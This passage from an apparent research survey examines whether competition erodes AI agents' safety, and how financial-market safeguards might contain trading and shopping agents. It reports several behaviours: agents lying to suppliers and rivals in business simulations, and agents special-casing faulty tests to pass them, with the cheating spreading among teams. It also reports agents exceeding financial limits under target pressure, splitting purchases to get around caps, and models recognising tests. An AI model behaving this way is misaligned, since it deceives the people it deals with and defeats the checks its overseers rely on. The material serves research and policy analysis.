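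Lying has also varied between models. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 largely avoided the deception its predecessors had used, but earned less than they had. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deception had returned with Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper quote that did not exist. The models all had much the same task, so differences in their training probably explain more of the variation than competition does.

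GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average solo balance, $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol's $14,428. Astra costs $810 to run for a simulated year, compared with $104 for Sol. After subtracting those costs, Astra is still about $380 ahead, but that difference is well within the variation between runs. A firm choosing between them purely by profit would have no clear reason to choose Sol, which did lie.

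*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined how competing agents treated each other. The researchers classified 2,583 e-mails from 20 arena games and found that 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. False claims were the most common, and a program checked them against the simulation's records.

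An agent that had received a misleading e-mail had 1.65 times the usual odds of sending one in reply, and an agent low on stock had 1.58 times the usual odds. If the usual chance were 12%, either figure would raise it to about 18%. The models that earned most were no more likely than the others to send misleading e-mails. These are correlations, and every game had several competitors, so the study can't show how the agents would have behaved with fewer competitors.

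The arena's instructions may have added to the pressure. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a prompt that threatened to shut down agents that performed poorly. The threat is fairly realistic, since businesses that lose money close, but it makes the effect of rivals harder to isolate.

Models can also recognise the test. In November 2026, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had remembered details from the paper describing the simulation. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. Recognising a test could make a model lie more than it would in a real business, if it concludes that nobody real will suffer, or less, if it suspects that its ethics are being tested.

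### Cheating among teammates

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that worked together instead of competing. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the method and main measure of each in advance.

Each agent had to write code for a problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. For example, the test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions prohibited code that recognised particular test inputs, and required agents to report a problem they could not solve. An agent cheated if it passed the test by writing such code, for example by returning 5 whenever the input was 2 + 2.

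When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

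Among agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing a single accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

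Agents seem to have learned from the accepted cheat both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. To test whether permission mattered, Vaid left the cheat in place and added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. Those agents knew that the cheat had failed review, so permission can't easily explain why they copied it.

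This is evidence of imitation, not of competitive pressure. In the two-broker game, a careful broker loses business to a careless one, but an honest agent in these experiments lost nothing when a teammate cheated. The only pressure on it came from the test, which honest code could not pass. When the record showed that six honest teammates had failed that test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

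Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The cheating did not always continue. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But the rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. About four-fifths of the agents used the same model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the exact rates may not apply to other work.

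This finding has no close parallel in the earlier markets. A trading or pricing program could react to a rival's orders or prices, but it could not see how the rival worked and copy its method within minutes. Agents that share notes or code can copy each other's methods that quickly, so one agent's shortcut could spread through a firm even if nobody there wanted to cut corners. If the shortcut also won customers, competition would give rival firms a reason to look for it.

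### Experiments that vary the pressure

*LCO* (2026) comes closest to varying the number of competitors while measuring harm. It describes a safeguard for language-model agents and tests it in a contest to write engaging posts. After each round, every agent saw the most engaging post and used it to write the next one. Adding agents did not produce a statistically significant increase in toxic language among agents with the safeguard. This result is encouraging, but a small test can miss a real effect. Agents also copied the winning post, so the contest mixed imitation with competition, and the researchers used GPT-3.5, an old model, to pick the winners.

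*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models into a simplified race to develop AI, with two to five players. Each player could develop slowly and safely, or faster with a risk of losing its final reward. The seven models behaved very differently. Some could recite the rules well but could not keep track of the game or calculate their expected payoffs, so any risks they took may have resulted from these errors rather than from competition.

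*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player behavioural experiment that links unsafe choices to being behind in the race. Trailing a rival may therefore matter more than simply having one. In both games the risk falls on the player who takes it, so neither tests what happens when a careless developer harms other people.

Several studies have found that agents break safety rules even when they have no rival. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) gave eight models financial tasks with set limits. Without being asked to break a rule, they did so in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases, depending on the model. In one test, every model refused a direct request to exceed a limit, but several exceeded it when given only a target return to meet.

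*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found that agents gave up safety rules when they could not reach their goal without breaking them. Models with more advanced reasoning did so faster, because they were better at writing justifications for it.

A demanding goal is therefore a better-supported cause of these failures than competition is. The two are related, since a firm with strong rivals is more likely to set demanding targets and to replace an agent that misses them. But the experiments only weakly support the claim that competition removes safety margins, because agents lied and broke rules in solo tests too, and hardly any study has compared many rivals with few.

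### Instructions, warnings and penalties

Telling agents to be honest is the easiest remedy, but it often fails. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* made false claims despite instructions to be truthful, and every agent in Vaid's experiments had the rule against cheating in its instructions. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about shared resources announced what they would do next. Their announcements were false 44% of the time when lying was forbidden and 65% when it was allowed. A ban seems to reduce lying somewhat, although these figures may include announcements by agents that later changed their plans.

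In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed by bidding for work. They usually deceived without being told that they could. Explicit permission led them to make more false claims but did not help them win single-round contests. *Evolving Deception* reports that deception did help agents that revised their methods after repeated contests. If so, a short experiment could make honesty look safer than it would be in a lasting market.

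Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In Vaid's teams, a warning in the group chat reduced cheating to 20% when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated despite the warning once the record had marked it as accepted. In a separate experiment without acceptance labels, the number of cheats fell from 61 in 80 with no warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

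Where the warning appeared also mattered. A note above an honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference, and 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat. Knight Capital's staff similarly failed to act on e-mails about its faulty program.

Online marketplaces could make dishonesty less profitable. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) sets up a market in which buyers rate sellers, and a version in which sellers can also offer a "truth warrant". A buyer can challenge a warranted claim, and if it was misleading, the seller pays a penalty and loses the income from the sale. Suppose an honest sale earns $2, a misleading one earns $5, and the penalty is $10. If *q* is the chance of a challenge, a misleading sale earns 5 × (1 − *q*) − 10*q* dollars on average, so an honest sale earns more when *q* is above 20%. The warrant has no effect if buyers' agents accept the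 first offer and never check the claims.

Reputation penalties have another problem, which is that the marketplace often can't tell whether a complaint is justified. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes a penalty that ignores complaints up to a set limit and counts damage to honest sellers as a drawback. For example, if 2% of satisfied buyers complain, an honest seller with 100 customers will exceed a limit of three complaints about one time in seven. A limit of five protects nearly all honest sellers, but if half of misled buyers complain, a seller that deceives four in every hundred customers will usually escape the penalty too.

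Changing how the model is trained may address the problem more directly. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading arguments. Teaching the model to detect invented evidence did not reliably make it more honest. Even the best combination involved a trade-off between honesty and persuasion. A firm that trained its model this way could therefore lose customers to a less scrupulous rival, much as a broker that kept its risk checks could lose customers to a faster broker.

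## Applying market safeguards to AI agents

Instructions and penalties are meant to change how an agent behaves. Financial markets also rely on limits that work regardless of what a trader intends, such as risk checks at the broker and trading halts at the exchange. Regulators are now asking whether similar limits could contain AI agents.

### How far agents have got in finance

Markets with many AI agents would resemble automated share trading in several ways. Agents can act faster than their owners can react. They belong to many firms and households, none of which sees the whole market, and they share services such as payment networks and news feeds.

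Language models are slow by trading standards, though. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that one published design takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. A ten-microsecond risk check would not noticeably slow such an agent, so competition for speed gives its owner much less reason to drop the check than it gave brokers before 2010.

Few financial firms let agents act freely. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published survey results in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Fewer firms (46%) let agents act within set restrictions, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy.

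Human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. The traders point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the survey supports it. Private investors may adopt trading agents sooner. Wang and Saxena cite the online broker Robinhood, which reported having more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

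### Where agent markets differ

Many agents run on a few underlying models. In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide, according to figures in Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. Kohli estimates how many independent investors a very large number of such agents would amount to:

independent investors = 1 / ((1 − *h*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × *H*))

Here *h* is the share of variation in agents' views that comes from each client's circumstances, and *ρ* is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all models. *H*, the sum of the providers' squared market shares, measures concentration. With *h* at 0.4, *ρ* at 0.48 and *H* at 0.66, millions of agents hold views as varied as those of about two people. Even with countless tiny providers, the number would rise only to about 3.5.

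If a few providers supply the models behind most AI agents, the buyers of a particular share are more likely to all withdraw at the same time. But other safety margins could be easier to keep, because a rule would have to bind only those few providers to reach most agents.

AI agents also make commitments in ordinary language and across many venues. A broker's software can check an order for 2,000 shares at $20 against a limit, but an e-mail promising to buy a supplier's whole stock on last year's terms is much harder to check. An agent can also make promises in several venues at once, and no single venue can add them up. Both problems make the loss of safety margins more likely.

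Rule 15c3-5 still makes a licensed broker responsible for an agent's orders on a US stock exchange, but an agent that shops or negotiates contracts may have no one in that role. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, describes a journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The user, the developer or the platform might be responsible, and each has less reason to pay for a check if another may bear the loss, which also makes safety margins more likely to be lost.

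Finally, agents can reason about the rules. If an owner caps each purchase at $1,000, an agent told to obtain $5,000 of goods may make five purchases. A daily limit on the total would prevent this, but a capable agent may find other ways around the rules. Some models also behave differently when tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary trading software. But an agent that understands a rule's purpose can also serve that purpose in situations the rule's writers did not foresee. If owners choose agents mainly by profit, the tendency to work around rules will probably matter more.

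### Human approval and market-wide halts

The Bank of England had long maintained that existing rules were adequate for AI. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human to approve everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift in the Bank's position.

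Suppose a firm's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. The firm would need ten or eleven people checking decisions for eight hours a day. If its rivals did not do the same, the firm would be slower and more expensive than they are, like the careful broker in the two-broker game. If it reviewed only the largest 1% of decisions, one person could finish in 50 minutes, so human approval remains practical for rare and costly actions.

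Breeden also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Exchanges could enforce a trading halt because every order for a listed share passes through a trading venue. But a halt would have to cover every venue, since the NYSE's halts in 2010 had little effect while its rivals stayed open.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to operate because exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, and owners might not label them honestly. Stopping agents could also deepen a fall in prices if they were placing many of the remaining bids.

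Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could threaten liquidity, collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A circuit breaker would not stop collusion that keeps spreads slightly too wide every day, because prices would never move far enough to trigger it.

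According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall had warned in an earlier speech that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. Regulators could hold every licensed firm to that standard, so no firm would gain an advantage by ignoring it. However, a manager can't easily prevent collusion that evades detection, and the threat doesn't apply to a private investor's agent.

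In its November 2026 assessment, the Financial Policy Committee called for stronger safeguards as agents gain authority. Business Quarter reports that the committee also found it unresolved who is liable, and who compensates the customer, when an agent's transaction goes wrong. The Bank has contributed to 12 practices for responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The board cannot enforce them, so a firm that pays for more testing cannot be sure its rivals will do the same.

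Berchem reports in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that the FCA's chief executive has said that in some areas "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore". Detailed rules may go out of date quickly, but guidance alone leaves the two-broker problem in place wherever using a safeguard means losing business.

Regulators could also supervise the companies that supply the models. The UK has a regime for companies that provide critical services to the financial system. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported in April that a parliamentary committee had criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into that regime by the end of the year. Supervising a few suppliers would affect many agents at once, although the agents' owners could switch to models that anyone can download and run.

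The Bank of England is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced the work in June. One aim listed on the project's poster is to compare language models with simpler, rule-based agents, which should help show whether the models are more likely to act alike.

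### Slower selling and varied triggers

Kohli's simulation compares measures that diversify agents' views with measures that change how agents trade. In the main version, AI agents manage savings for many clients and together hold 5% of the stock market. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US companies, chooses how much of each stock to hold and applies automatic risk rules every day.

One common rule has an agent sell some of a client's shares when prices become more volatile, and another has it sell half after a loss of 15%. Suppose a client has $60,000 in shares and the first rule aims to keep volatility at or below 12%. If volatility rises from 12% to 24%, the agent sells half, or $30,000. This protects the client, but if millions of agents apply the same rule to the same data, they all sell together.

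Kohli measured the severe falls that the agents themselves caused, using a threshold that only the worst 1% of five-day periods exceeded.

| Measure applied to all agents | Change in severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | About 0% |
| Large random variation in agents' views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' daily trading once it becomes very heavy | −35% |
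| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| Slower trades, the cap and different settings together | −63% |

Together, the last three measures would shrink a 2% fall to about 0.7%. Using more model providers made little difference because an agent that avoids one share usually buys another. Differences between models' choices therefore affect individual shares more than the whole market, whereas the risk rules make agents sell everything at once.

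The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent reacted to volatility, giving agents different settings reduced severe falls by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. When every agent reacted to losses, slower trading reduced severe falls by 34%, while different settings had no clear effect.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined measures in place. They made the 2008 fall slightly shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom. The danger is therefore greatest in fast crashes.

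The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients, but Kohli applied them to every agent at once. If only one platform slowed its selling, its clients could do worse. Suppose a client wants to sell 500 shares while rival agents push the price down. Selling them all on the first day at an average of $98 raises $49,000, while selling 100 that day at $98 and 400 later at $95 raises $47,800. The slower client gains if the price recovers, but the platform can't promise a recovery.

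Giving agents different settings should be easier for one platform to adopt alone. The platform could keep the average setting the same while having some clients' agents sell a little earlier and others a little later. It might still have to explain to a client why another client's agent sold at a better price.

The cap needs a supervisor because no platform can see how much all the others are trading. Kohli proposes that platforms use cryptography to combine their totals without revealing each platform's figures, then add random noise to protect individual clients. With 10 million clients, the cap worked as well as with exact data. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23 days in every 100.

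Kohli's simulation uses agents that follow fixed rules rather than language models, so it can't show whether a language model would try to get around its risk limits. It also leaves out traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. The simulation is better evidence for which kinds of measure to try than for the exact size of their effects.

Diversity of models matters more when one model is faulty or under attack. In Kohli's simulation, false information fed to a provider with 80% of the agents lowered the market by about 1.05%. The same attack on one of ten equal providers lowered it by 0.19%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that attacking a model becomes more rewarding as more agents use it. An individual firm still has little reason to choose a less popular model, because it alone bears any loss of quality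 while the whole market shares the benefit.

### Limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested how language models react to false news. They gave three models a position in a stock and showed them a fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models did the same when shown the hoax press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

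The researchers then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the price in every run, because the agents' sell orders all arrived within one decision cycle. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large companies did not start in any of 300 runs. In a separate test without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell turned a 9.2% crash into a 17.3% crash.

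Two safeguards removed both effects. One automatically froze orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other set hard loss limits outside the model. Because decisions took four minutes, a model asked to stop trading might not respond until the crash was over.

Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described a halt that bypassed the model. Seven had published code, and none of the seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. This is poor evidence that competition removed a margin, because these were research designs and the published code could not place real orders. The missing limits look more like the missing price ceiling in the $23 million book case. Their absence could still cause trouble if companies copy the designs.

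An owner can add both safeguards on its own with little loss of speed. An agent that freezes after a headline avoids selling at the bottom if the headline is false, but if it is true, the agent sells later than its rivals and gets a worse price. A broker could require such limits of all its clients, but the clients might then move to another broker.

US brokers' existing checks would not be enough, because 400 clients could each sell an ordinary-sized position without exceeding their own limits. Someone would also have to monitor their combined sales, as Kohli's cap requires.

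### Speculators that plan together

Trading agents could also cause harm by planning well. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by the finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, which found that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

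For example, speculators might buy a share they know is worth $10 and push its price to $11. If other investors follow the trend and push the price to $13, the speculators can sell to them at a profit, and the late buyers lose money when the price returns to $10. Each speculator would like to sell before the others, so stronger competition between them could make the plan fail.

Limits on the size of orders or losses would probably miss this behaviour, since every order could be small and profitable. A supervisor that can compare orders from many firms has a better chance of finding it. If only one firm ordered its agents not to take part and the other speculators could carry on, that firm would give up the profit without protecting anyone.

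### Payment systems as a checkpoint

Outside share trading, AI agents don't all go through an exchange, but most need to pay for things. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity, proposed using payment systems to control the agents. Banks and card networks already have to monitor payments and block illegal ones.

Under this proposal, owners would register any account an agent controls. Regulators could limit what the agent may buy or how much it may spend, and payment companies would flag unusual transactions. In an emergency, the authorities could cut agents off from payments as a kill switch. Denton suggested that central banks might handle emergencies and consumer regulators registration, or that a new authority could do both.

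A payment company that was alone in imposing tight limits on agents could lose business to its competitors, because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had all announced plans to let agents make payments by the time Denton wrote. Some financial institutions have nevertheless restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. An institution may accept losing business if it expects to pay for agents' mistakes.

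Owners could evade registration by giving an agent their ordinary card details. Agents could also use cryptocurrency, although Denton points out that they would usually have to exchange it for ordinary money at some point, and regulators could check them then. Limits on each account would not stop a large group from acting together, since a million agents spending $100 each would spend $100 million in total. Stopping an agent from selling shares it already holds would still require a control at the broker or exchange, because a payment block would not prevent the sale.

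### Bounded agent markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed designing separate markets for AI agents before such markets form by accident. They called these markets sandbox economies and distinguished them by how easily trade and its effects can cross into the human economy. A less permeable boundary would make failures easier to contain.

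Suppose agents trade with each other in credits, and the market's operator lets them convert at most $1 million of credits in total into ordinary money each hour. If a fault creates $50 million of false debts within a minute and staff notice after two hours, no more than $2 million will have left the market. The limit would also delay honest sellers' payments.

The operator could enforce this boundary because it would handle every conversion. But if only one operator adopted a strict limit, it might lose sellers to a market that paid immediately. The limit would have to apply to competing agent markets too, and payment companies would have to refuse to serve any that ignored it.

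Tomašev and colleagues also warned of high-frequency negotiation, in which agents bargain at speeds like those of high-frequency trading. A boundary around the market would not slow these negotiations, but the operator could do so by holding a batch auction of sealed offers once a minute. A buyer's agent that waited a minute on its own would lose only the offers that expired in that time.
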